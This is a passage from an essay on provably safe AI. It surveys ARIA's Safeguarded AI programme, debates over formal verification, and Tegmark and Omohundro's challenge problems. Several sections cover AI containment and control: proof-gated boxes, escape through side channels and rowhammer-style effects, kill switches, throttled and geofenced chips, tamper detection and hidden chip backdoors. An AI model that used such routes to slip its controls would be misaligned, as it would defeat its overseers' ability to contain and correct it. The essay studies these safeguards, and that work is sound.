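In a small example of the first kind of proof, a robot starts 13 steps from the edge of a staircase and drives away from it. Each move has a 3/4 chance of taking the robot one step further away and a 1/4 chance that its wheels slip and it slides one step closer. To bound the chance that it ever falls, we give each distance d from the edge a score of (1/3)^d.

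1. At the edge, where d = 0, the score is 1.
2. From any other distance, the average score after the next move is ¼ × (1/3)^(d−1) + ¾ × (1/3)^(d+1). This works out as exactly (1/3)^d, so on average the score never rises.
3. The score is never negative, and a robot that has fallen keeps a score of 1. The chance of a fall therefore cannot exceed the average score, which cannot exceed the score at the start.
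4. The starting score is (1/3)^13, or about 6.3 × 10^-7.

This bound covers any number of moves, so the risk does not add up as it did when each action had its own bound. Supporting the same figure by simulation with 95% confidence would take nearly five million runs without a fall. A score that never rises on average, called a supermartingale, can be very hard to find, but checking a proposed one only requires confirming an inequality.

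If the engineers know only that the wheels slip on at most 30% of moves, they can use (3/7)^d instead, which gives a bound of about 1.6 × 10^-5. This guarantee is 26 times weaker, but it holds for every slip rate up to 30%. On a polished floor where the wheels slip at least half the time, neither bound applies and the robot is certain to fall eventually.

The second kind of proof concerns inference, which means working backwards from data to causes, as a doctor does from symptoms to diseases. Exact inference is usually too slow, so programs estimate the answer from many random samples. With some methods, the estimate provably approaches the right answer as the number of samples grows, but a user has to stop sampling at some point and needs to know how far off the estimate could be. Rare events require an especially tight limit on the error. Probabilities that are always within 0.001 of the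 true ones are good enough for most purposes, but if a program with that accuracy reports a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the real risk could be slightly more than one in a thousand.

Researchers have tools for parts of this problem. Probabilistic model checkers such as Storm can analyse models with finitely many states, but going through every state becomes impractical for large models. For bigger systems, researchers train a neural network to act as the score, then check that it has the required properties. Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current methods of this kind either need an accurate model or fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large domains.

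ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British government research programme, includes a theory project on supermartingales for more complicated specifications and another on analysing probabilistic programs using types, the labels that programming languages attach to data. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, still lists as an aim a modelling language that is not restricted to finite or discrete sets of states. She warns that finding an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible, and hopes that learned certificates will do instead. Progress in this area has been much less dramatic than for ordinary programs.

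### World models that an AI learns

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. Doing the same for an economy or an ecosystem may be impossible, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to build much of these models. A language model could describe the system in probabilistic programs that people could read. Alternatively, a neural network could estimate how likely each of many theories is, given the data, instead of relying on a single theory. Considering many theories is meant to prevent the confident mistakes that learned models tend to make in unfamiliar situations.

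Delgrange proposes an agent that keeps learning its world model while it works and tracks how far to trust it. His example is a warehouse delivery robot that has mostly travelled along the main corridor. Its model predicts that a little-used shortcut is safe and quick, but the robot has never seen the forklifts there. The agent estimates its model's error for each region, and the verifier marks the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

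If the robot comes across something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model proposes a revised specification and writes a small program that describes the changed warehouse. A probabilistic model checker tests the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples. The language model corrects the program, the robot tries out the resulting plan, and the cycle starts again. Successful checks could also serve as rewards for training the language model.

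This would address the 1% problem directly, because it treats the model's error as something to measure and reduce. However, the paper sets out a research agenda and does not describe a working system. Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the agent has already explored everything, or that the data will not change. These estimates are weakest in places the agent has never been, where the error matters most. Also, if the same language model writes the world model, the specification and the plan, a single misunderstanding could affect all three without the model checker detecting it.

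### How much the framework can cover

Ammann thinks the framework is best suited to non-chaotic domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not offer it as a complete answer to AI risk. She does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She hopes that many narrow applications will add up to something broad, and that securing critical infrastructure will give humanity more time to deal with the remaining risks.

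Hatfield-Dodds wrote with frustration that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but say that near-future AI in general needs rigorous guarantees when they argue that the approach is important. He conceded that different people often make the two arguments. The complaint still seems fair to me, because a company could use a powerful model to balance a power grid under a strict guarantee and also sell the same model as a chatbot with no guarantee.

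Supporters are themselves modest about the current state of the art. In April 2025 more than a hundred researchers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Tegmark, Russell and Bengio sat on the planning committee, and Dalrymple contributed. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), states that quantitative guarantees could provide a strong foundation for safe systems, with risk limits like those for jet engines. It also states that, with the models and methods of the time, these techniques could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave. AI has since become better at proving things about code, which helps with the verifier but does not provide a world model for a general-purpose assistant or a specification of how it should behave.

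### ARIA's programme

Hatfield-Dodds also called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old, and pointed to projects at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027.

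Dalrymple planned to use frontier AI for valuable work in safety-critical domains, with mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to persuade people that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Mathematicians and programmers would build a language and software for world models, specifications and proofs, a machine-learning team would train AI to use these tools, and other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, and *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams started work on the applications.

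Two of the three parts have since changed completely. ARIA had planned to give a single organisation £18 million for all the machine learning, with applications due on 1 October 2025. By late November it had cancelled the grant, and the money went to the tools instead. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, so he now expected most of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help.

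ARIA then dropped the second phase of the physical applications. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this had proved wrong. Demonstrating a safer way to offer such AI would therefore achieve less. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

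ARIA is giving eight projects a total of £22 million to prove that software and hardware in real use are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can set more ambitious goals as AI improves, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice for a further round, offers teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each and says that a red team with AI tools will try to break into what they build.

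ARIA reports preparatory results from the physical applications. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses, which it is now working with companies to build and test. This work has not yet produced a verified bound on the harm an AI might do in the physical world. The cybersecurity projects may produce results sooner, but these would mostly be machine-checked proofs that code is correct. Such proofs are closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 than to guarantees stated as probabilities.

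## The case against relying on proof

ARIA moved towards a use of formal verification that most critics already supported when it dropped the second phase of its physical applications and turned to software. These critics accept that a proof holds for its mathematical model, but they doubt that anyone can model and specify the dangers that make people worry about advanced AI. Some would rather see the effort go elsewhere.

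### The missing examples

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that engineers should be sceptical of anyone who promises a proof that a physical system cannot cause a particular harm. He finds no such guarantee for any engineered system in the physical world. No drone comes with a proof that it cannot crash, and no DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that it cannot make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money even without AI, so he reasons that if they were remotely practical, several examples would come to mind immediately.

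Engineers calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, but Dickson points out that they treat the result as an estimate. He thinks seeking rough estimates for AI would be much more reasonable. However, an estimate that a DNA machine makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is far less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. He thinks most advocates are promising the guarantee.

Omohundro replied below the essay that the slow adoption of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles, but he expected both the need and the tools to change quickly as attackers grew more powerful and AI got better at mathematics. This was a good reply for software, since AI has made proofs like seL4's far cheaper. Lower costs help less with the drone, because even if proofs were free, its manufacturer would still need a trustworthy model of wind, birds and worn propellers.

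### The Mars lander

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee, by his account, that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. The guarantee did not cover the descent, the mission as a whole, or even a failure caused by a defective transistor in the computer that ran the software.

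Dickson's source, Hupcey and Campbell's *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*, describes a narrower use of proof than he does. The engineers applied PropCheck to the electronics of one navigation system, which compared camera images of the ground with stored ones and corrected the lander's course. A configurable chip at the centre of the system processed the images. PropCheck explores every state such a chip might enter, whereas simulation can try only some of them. Related tools checked that signals passing between parts of the chip with different clocks would not make it hang. Campbell works for Siemens, which sells the tools, and the article's title credits them with far more than they checked. The correction strengthens Dickson's argument, since the proofs covered even less of the landing than he thought.

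He adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%. But these failures were accidents, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest part of a system. If that is the software, proofs could remove much more than a fifth of the risk, at least until the attacker finds another way in.

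### Five challenges

Dickson sets out five challenges and draws a limitation from each. The first is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while AI acts in the world. He uses self-driving cars as his example because companies have spent heavily on them and lives are at stake. Engineers verify some properties of the onboard models, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Its sensors are noisy, and its designers may not even know how many people and vehicles will be around it. Dickson concludes that the most anyone can expect is a guarantee about a rough approximation of an AI's behaviour over a short period. Dalrymple and colleagues consider tests inadequate because an adversary may find a dangerous input that the testers missed. Dickson replies that an adversary could also exploit this approach by looking for errors in the rough model.

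Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. He thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years, though his opponents dispute this. His other example is a chatbot that might spread misinformation. A user could post its answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer cannot tell whose minds to model. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. Dickson therefore expects strong guarantees against few, if any, of the most important threats.

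Even a perfect model of a system needs data about the system's starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but Dickson thinks collecting that data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map contains 57,000 cells and takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. One of the scientists thought a complete map was unlikely within the next few decades. Dickson infers that, for most AI threats, the data needed for strong guarantees will not be available in the near term.

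Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that only exact predictions need complete data. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she notes that nobody has proved a limit on the approximation's error. The robot therefore shows that a rough model can be useful, which Dickson never denied, but it provides little evidence about guarantees.

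Dickson's fourth challenge is that AI will help too late. He accepted in 2024 that AI would get better at finding proofs, and it has. In his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in one year. Dickson is concerned about the modelling and specification that must come before a proof. He defines AGI as roughly equal to a human expert, and human experts have already put millions of hours into physics, biology and brain mapping without getting close to the necessary models. He doubts that even several orders of magnitude more experts would be enough, so he expects major help only from superintelligence, if at all. By then, people would already have faced the dangers that the proofs were supposed to prevent.

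This is partly a guess about how much a huge increase in effort could achieve. AI well short of superintelligence already helps with some models. For example, it helped Ebner find the flaws in the model behind SafeJIT. That is encouraging for proofs about computers, but less so for proofs about human bodies, which have no equivalent of a processor's manual.

Dickson's last challenge is that users may be unable to check that a proof applies to the system they are using. Anyone with a proof checker can verify a theorem, but the buyer of a DNA machine also has to know that the theorem describes this particular machine, with no secret backdoor or manufacturing defect. The user of an online chatbot cannot examine the hardware it runs on at all. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspections, which AI companies would probably refuse and which could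 create security risks. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would still have to trust the hardware.

### Is Dickson attacking the right claim?

Martinez Suñe, a commenter on the essay, correctly objected that Guaranteed Safe AI does not rely on a 0% failure rate, because its specifications can include probabilities of harm. Dickson's evidence that advocates want certainty comes from Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, but he applies it to Dalrymple and colleagues as well. Another commenter complained that Dickson attacks a stronger version of the proposals than their authors intended. In this commenter's view, the proposal was to check narrower properties, such as whether a synthesis machine can make certain known pathogens, and nobody proposed to simulate human bodies.

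The complaint is less convincing when applied to Tegmark and Omohundro. They gave narrow examples, but they also wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would refuse any design that was not "provably safe for humans", and that provably safe systems could counteract every risk in a long list of AI catastrophes. Dickson took those sentences literally. His objections about modelling also apply to probabilistic guarantees, which need a world model too.

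### A tester's objections

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a library that about a million developers use to test Python programs on randomly generated inputs. He attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, but he does not believe the paper's core claims. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that he likes formal verification and wants it to be part of safety research, but that many papers overclaim. He sorts the proposals by what people hope to verify: the network, its effects on the world, or software that AI writes.

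Hatfield-Dodds considers the network's weights intractable. Even a small model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. One could simplify the problem by treating them as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. In a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. He thinks this makes conclusions about real numbers completely irrelevant to the actual model. That is too strong, because engineers can sometimes bound the rounding error, but doing so makes an already enormous problem harder. Tegmark and Omohundro do not propose to verify the weights either.

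Hatfield-Dodds uses Guaranteed Safe AI as his example of trying to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world. He argues that it only replaces one problem with another, because its advocates would have to convince him that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen. The replacement can still be progress if the new problem is easier to inspect, which is more likely for a power grid than for a chatbot.

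He broadly supports using AI to develop verified tools and software, but objects to treating this as a substitute for work on the safety of generally capable AI. He does not expect explicit software to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so he thinks people will keep using neural networks for those tasks and will have to deal with the risks. He also thinks that an AI intended only as a tool will not remain one. Someone can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and carry out those commands.

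Omohundro proposes that infrastructure block any action that lacks a proof. That would stop the loop only if the robot itself were built to require one, which again depends on the worldwide hardware standard.

### Why two advocates of stopping do not ask for proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with present knowledge, but on the book's website they answer no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They think a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle.

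Their reason is that any proof about behaviour in the real world depends on beliefs about how the world works, which may be wrong. They cite Einstein's remark that the laws of mathematics are certain only insofar as they do not refer to reality. Their example is an attack called rowhammer. Suppose someone proves, from a computer's circuit diagram and the theoretical behaviour of transistors, that a program cannot change memory cell 2. The program can still change the cells on either side, 1 and 3, so rapidly that the electromagnetic disturbance alters cell 2 without the program writing to it. The theorem holds for ideal transistors, but not for the real ones in the computer.

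Engineers can add rowhammer to their model, but a superintelligence might be the first to discover the next such effect. The example is therefore more worrying when the goal is to contain a superintelligence than when it is to protect an ordinary server. Unmodeled effects are also a problem for the chips in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, even though proving that a chip runs only certified code does not require proving that any AI is good.

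Yudkowsky and Soares also say that such a proof, even if possible, would probably not be worthwhile. They approve of society taking justified risks, and say their argument is not about a tiny risk that is hard to eliminate. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, rather than one with faulty seatbelts. They believe scientists are so far from knowing how to make a vastly superhuman AI friendly that disaster is the predictable result of going ahead. Tegmark and Omohundro also fear an adversary more intelligent than any human, but they see proof as a way to proceed.

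### Verification as one layer of defence

Some people who work on formal verification think it is very valuable for ordinary software but of little use for proving that an AI will behave well. Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on the subject, defends this position in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025). He points out that a proof cannot correct a bad specification and that it leaves open side channels, which are routes around the model such as the time or electricity a computation uses.

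Dougherty therefore compares verification to a slice of Swiss cheese, one of several layers of defence, each with holes. He complains that earlier position papers caused problems by taking the opposite view. Omohundro once told him by email that he would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world than fully embrace layered defence. Both want much more verified software, but they disagree about how much proof can achieve.

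Dougherty calls proofs about the learned network itself a "nonstarter". He thinks a specification of human morality, or even of a mechanical device, would contain loopholes that a powerful AI could exploit. He is more confident about pure functions, code that computes an output from an input and affects nothing else. Much of the code people depend on has other effects, and he thinks proofs about those are a long way off.

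One use of proof that Dougherty supports is hardening infrastructure. A researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI told him that their survival plan depended heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, and asked him to make sure it wasn't broken. Dougherty argues that the threat of superintelligence could justify protecting a power grid far more than human attackers would warrant, because that would make it harder for an escaped AI to take over.

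The other use is a box in which an AI can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification. Dougherty thinks an arbitrary superintelligence could probably escape through a side channel. He is betting that AI will become far better than humans at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, which would leave a period when the box is useful.

The sceptics agree with much of this. Dickson wants engineers to keep verifying code, especially as AI may soon run power plants and water treatment facilities. He also expects cars and drones to become safer by checking proofs about their approximate world models as they operate. One commenter on his essay, a self-described "great proponent of proof-carrying code", gave examples of its uses, such as proving that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but found the proposals Dickson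 was criticising "wildly unrealistic".

### The questions that divide them

- **Can AI write the proofs?** Dickson largely conceded this for code, so the remaining doubts concern scale and the harder work of modelling.
- **Can interpretability make neural networks provable?** Few people still expect to verify a large network directly. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI can extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary software, while Hatfield-Dodds expects some abilities to stay in the network.
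- **Can people write down the requirements?** Both sides accept that they can for a login system. They disagree about harm, deception and human values, and about whether narrower requirements would protect against enough.
- **Can a proof reach the physical world?** Ammann thinks a cautious, inexact model can support a real guarantee. Dickson thinks it can support only an estimate, and an intelligent adversary would make the difference matter more.
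- **Is proof possible in principle, and is it necessary?** Omohundro considers a complex system without a proof very unlikely to be safe. Hatfield-Dodds and Dougherty would combine proofs with other defences, while Yudkowsky and Soares would stop building towards superintelligence.

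## The thirteen challenge problems

Tegmark and Omohundro end their 2023 paper with thirteen research problems, most of which bear on one of the questions that divide supporters of proof from sceptics. Tegmark and Omohundro rarely say what would count as a solution, so most of the tests in the table's third column go beyond what they wrote.

| Problem | What it asks for | What would count as solving it | Disputed question |
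|---|---|---|---|
| Automated verification | AI that proves programs correct without human help | Given real software and a specification, AI reliably finds a proof at a cost ordinary projects can afford | Can AI write the proofs? |
| Verification benchmarks | A large database of correct programs with specifications and proofs | The database exists, and AI systems that score well on it also do well on other software | Can AI write the proofs? |
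| Probabilistic programs | Proofs that bad outcomes are rare and that a program learned correctly from its data | A tool proves useful bounds for programs large enough to serve as world models | Can a proof reach the physical world? |
| Quantum verification | An extension of formal verification to quantum computing | A checker accepts proofs about quantum programs and treats ordinary programs as a special case | Can a proof reach the physical world? |
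| Automated interpretability | AI that extracts what a neural network has learned | AI turns a network in practical use into ordinary code that does the job as well | Can interpretability make neural networks provable? |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Trained networks paired with known algorithms | Researchers can score any extraction tool against known answers | Can interpretability make neural networks provable? |
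| Compliant hardware | A formal theory of physical devices as rigorous and practical as the one for software | Engineers can prove limits on what a device does, including the error in their model of it | Can a proof reach the physical world? |
| Compliant governance | Laws, incentives and institutions that withstand very clever adversaries | No obvious test for the whole problem | Can people write down the requirements? |
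| Tamper detection | Proof that a device notices every physically possible attack | The proof covers all attacks up to a stated strength, and experts fail to get past the real device | Can a proof reach the physical world? |
| Valid sensors | Justified confidence in what sensors report | A proven limit on how often a group of sensors misleads its users when an attacker controls some of them | Can a proof reach the physical world? |
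| Design for transparency | Hardware that people can inspect for hidden flaws | Inspectors find every planted flaw above a stated size | Can a proof reach the physical world? |
| Network robustness | Networks of provable contracts that survive attacks | A proof that the network still enforces its rules after losing a stated number of devices | Can a proof reach the physical world? |
| Useful applications | Products that motivate people to build the tools | A product works in practice, and experts who know its design cannot defeat it | Requirements and the physical world |

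None of the thirteen problems is about writing specifications in general, the task that Tegmark and Omohundro reserve for humans. The closest is one of their six suggested applications, determining which principles, from Asimov's laws of robotics to the OECD's principles, people can and should make precise enough to serve as specifications. Solving all thirteen would also not settle whether proof is necessary.

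Four of the other applications need only short specifications. "Mortal AI" would stop running after an expiry date, and "geofenced AI" would run only in permitted places, as determined by a positioning module in the hardware. "Throttled AI" would run on chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, an idea Tegmark and Omohundro credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would share them out among its chips. The fourth application is a kill switch, which would work by withholding tokens that expire quickly. The chips would only have to check a time, a place or a token, so these controls could work even on a neural network that nobody understands.

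The remaining application is a guarantee of least privilege, the rule that every program or user should have access only to what its legitimate purpose requires. This guarantee is harder to specify because someone has to define the legitimate purpose.

### How the problems depend on one another

The 2023 scheme needs automated verification, since people cannot spend 20 person-years on each program as they did on seL4. It also needs compliant hardware, because an attacker could otherwise run unproved code on an ordinary chip. The hardware in turn needs tamper detection, since it is of little use if someone can open it and disconnect the proof checker.

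Tamper detection needs sensors for temperature, magnetic fields, pressure and the like. But a sensor's report is of little use if an attacker can replace it in transit. The sensor can sign its reports with a cryptographic key, but protecting that key requires tamper detection, so engineers have to solve tamper detection and secure reporting together.

Sensors that watch for tampering do not help if the chip already had a flaw when it left the factory. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. A proof about the chip's intended digital circuit would not cover the capacitor, which is not part of that circuit. They suggest protecting the manufacturing process and designing chips so that inspectors can find such additions.

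An attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any single device. A device can keep its keys secret by erasing them when it detects tampering, but this also gives the attacker an easy way to disable it. The network therefore has to keep working when some devices are lost.

John von Neumann, one of the pioneers of computing, studied how to build reliable systems from parts that fail at random. Suppose three devices vote on whether to allow an action, and each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least two devices are, which has a probability of

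3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Voting makes random errors about 34 times rarer, but an attacker who can take over any two of the devices can make the majority wrong every time. A theorem about network robustness must therefore state how many devices the attacker can control, and for a simple majority vote that number must be fewer than half.

Automated interpretability is less essential because AI might write conventional software directly. It would become essential if AI could do this only after becoming dangerous, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider possible. Verification of probabilistic programs matters for guarantees about uncertain outcomes, but a chip can enforce an expiry date without it. Quantum verification would help with devices that classical models don't describe well enough.

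Governance is essential and the least well defined of the thirteen problems. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that technical work will not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

Several of the problems are worth solving even if the full scheme never works. Automated verification would make ordinary software more secure, and hospitals and power stations could use sensors that are hard to fool. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise expect verified sensors, geofencing and remote kill switches to be useful even if their more ambitious proposals prove infeasible.

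### Judging a solution

Of the thirteen, the interpretability benchmark comes closest to having a ready-made test. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest training a network on pairs of unsorted and sorted lists produced by a known algorithm, such as Quicksort. Researchers then receive the network, perhaps with the training data, and must automatically extract whatever sorting algorithm it has learned. Scoring needs some care because the network may have learned a different algorithm. If judges compared answers only with Quicksort, a tool that correctly described the network's method could score lower than one that guessed Quicksort.

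Compliant governance is much vaguer. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, the 2024 essay by Omohundro and Goldhaber, one person doubted that anyone could formalise social systems and their desirable properties in time. Omohundro suggested formalising mechanisms such as prediction markets and quadratic voting, so that people can be confident future infrastructure implements them.

In quadratic voting, *n* votes on an issue cost *n*² credits, so a voter with 100 credits can buy 10 votes. If the voter splits the credits evenly among four false identities, each can buy 5 votes, for a total of 20. An engineer could prove that the voting software always charges the right price, and the software would still meet that specification when a voter cheats this way. A usable criterion for governance would have to include what attackers may do, such as inventing identities or paying bribes, and which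 outcomes the rules must still prevent. The commenter replied that proving correct implementation was a much lower ambition than the essay had suggested, and would not address dangers such as AI-created bioweapons.

The essay also contains a problem with an unusually sharp criterion, a "provably unpickable mechanical lock". Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and bet $10,000 against $1,000 that it would fail. He and his opponent, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agreed on detailed terms:

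- By the end of 2026, someone must have a design with a formal proof that nobody can pick the lock mechanically, and must have made at least three matching copies.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and anyone who wants to attack the lock must be able to study the design in advance.
- By the end of 2027, experts must have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. If anyone succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
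- If nobody makes a credible attempt on a verified lock, each side gives half its stake to charity.
- An arbiter settles disputes.

These terms test both the proof and the model behind it, because a lock with a valid proof could still open if the proof left out some real property of the metal. The word "pick" is the weak point. One commenter asked whether it would cover an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. Omohundro replied that any formal security claim holds only against a specified class of attackers. He also suggested separating the part of the lock that senses the key's shape from the part that checks it, because today's locks do both in one place and lockpickers exploit this.

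A similar bet could test geofenced AI. The terms would need to state how much equipment the attackers have, how far the chip must be from its permitted area, and how long they have to make it run.

### Later lists

In *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro and Goldhaber proposed fourteen projects. The first would develop better methods for writing specifications, and a later one would build a library of specifications that engineers can combine and reuse. The essay also adds translation between formal languages, so that programmers using the verification language Dafny can use theorems proved in Lean. Other additions include a formal model of mechanical engineering and small demonstration networks, such as a provably secure camera system, that governments could adopt quickly after an AI disaster.

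The new list drops quantum verification and both interpretability problems. It also no longer includes automating verification as a separate project, presumably because Omohundro and Goldhaber expected AI companies and researchers to manage that anyway. They advised preparing for future AI tools instead of putting large efforts into building systems with 2024 tools. They wrote that a verified controller for an industrial process might take a team a year to build in 2024, but that two years later an AI might produce one from a specification in an afternoon.

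Hatfield-Dodds found most of the fourteen projects too vague to have an opinion on. One project would give popular machine-learning methods "a range of provable bounds on behavior", but a bound can be correct and still useless. For example, given only that *x* is between 0 and 1, a simple method of calculating with ranges places *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Hatfield-Dodds therefore offered to bet that nobody would complete this project with nontrivial bounds. Omohundro answered that more sophisticated methods can find much tighter bounds.

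Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the difficulties of building a world model, a specification and a verifier, and then outline eight applications, but they do not number their open problems. The most precise application is translating a program from one language to another. The new program has to behave like the original and avoid specified kinds of security flaw, and the world model consists of the permitted inputs and the attacker's abilities. The least precise is an AI that stabilises the climate without harming the health of the ecosystem, because they define neither stability nor health. Compared with the 2023 agenda, they add learned world models and specifications but largely leave out governance. They treat extracting a network's algorithm and proving things about it as an alternative to their own approach.

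More recent lists concentrate on software and the computers that run AI. Under "Guaranteed safety by design", *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists turning learned algorithms into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from verified parts, starting with the hardware. It points out that turning learned algorithms into verified code also limits what an AI can do, since the code would contain only part of the AI's knowledge.

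*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes proofs about data centres where many AI agents share machines. One project would put a proven limit on how fast information can pass between agents. Success could be clearly defined, for instance as a maximum number of bits per second, provided the proof's model includes every channel the agents could use. Another project would prove that when an AI rewrites a program to run faster, the new version behaves like the original and is just as secure.

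Least privilege reappears in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A companion report lists it as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, along with interruptibility, which has a similar purpose to the kill switch. Developers and companies are meant to follow these principles, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro wanted hardware that provably enforces them.

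*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, an essay from early 2026, adds the problem of finding bugs in the proof checker's own logic and code. The 2023 list had concentrated on protecting the hardware that checks proofs. The Lean bug found later in 2026 shows why this new problem belongs on the list. The essay also proposes a theory of when an agent's harmless-looking tools combine to give it a dangerous ability, such as communicating secretly with other agents. Its technical problems do not include sensors, locks or other physical devices.

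The essay's last technical problem is to build tools that make specifications easier to write, and the essay argues that the others probably cannot be solved in practice without them. One commenter thought better tools would not be enough, because people would still have to find out whether they had written the right specifications. The essay's author agreed.

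## Can AI write the proofs?

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over the two hardest parts of producing verified software: writing the code and proving it correct. Much of their evidence was a trend on a mathematical benchmark. By late 2026 AI agents had proved facts about the compiled code of more than a hundred open-source libraries and had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines that a computer can check. The forecast has largely come true for programs of moderate size that do one thing at a time and have a clear specification. It is less certain for programs that are very large or run several tasks at once.

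### The evidence in 2023

OpenAI's GPT-f, a language model that suggested proof steps for a separate program to verify, proved 56.5% of the theorems in a Metamath benchmark in 2020. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search reached 82.6% in 2022. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rise, starting from an earlier score of 21%.

This was good evidence that AI was improving quickly, but weaker evidence that it could write proofs about software. People had already proved all these theorems, whereas proving a real program correct can require thousands of intermediate facts that nobody has written down.

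Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that splitting a proof into independent parts cuts the search exponentially. Splitting their 40-symbol example into four parts reduces the search from a trillion strings to at most 4 × 2^10 = 4,096. In general, splitting an n-symbol proof into k equal parts reduces the search from 2^n strings to at most k × 2^(n/k).

Someone still has to find a split that works. Suppose a language model suggests splits and only one in a thousand leads to a proof. Searching a thousand splits completely would still mean checking only about four million strings, so the argument holds even if most suggestions fail. It fails if good splits are so rare that finding one is as hard as finding the proof. HyperTree Proof Search also relied on splitting. A single step could replace a goal with several smaller ones, all of which it then had to prove.

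### Draft, check, repair

Today's AI provers mostly write whole drafts and correct them. Bursuc and colleagues, whose co-authors include both Tegmark and the more sceptical Dougherty, used a simple version of the method:

1. The model receives a specification, with gaps where the program and the proof should go.
2. It fills in the gaps.
3. A script looks for signs of cheating, and the proof checker runs on the completed file.
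4. If either finds a problem, the model reads the error messages and tries again. It had five attempts at most tasks.

The model can change the program as well as the proof, so it can switch to a program that is easier to prove correct.

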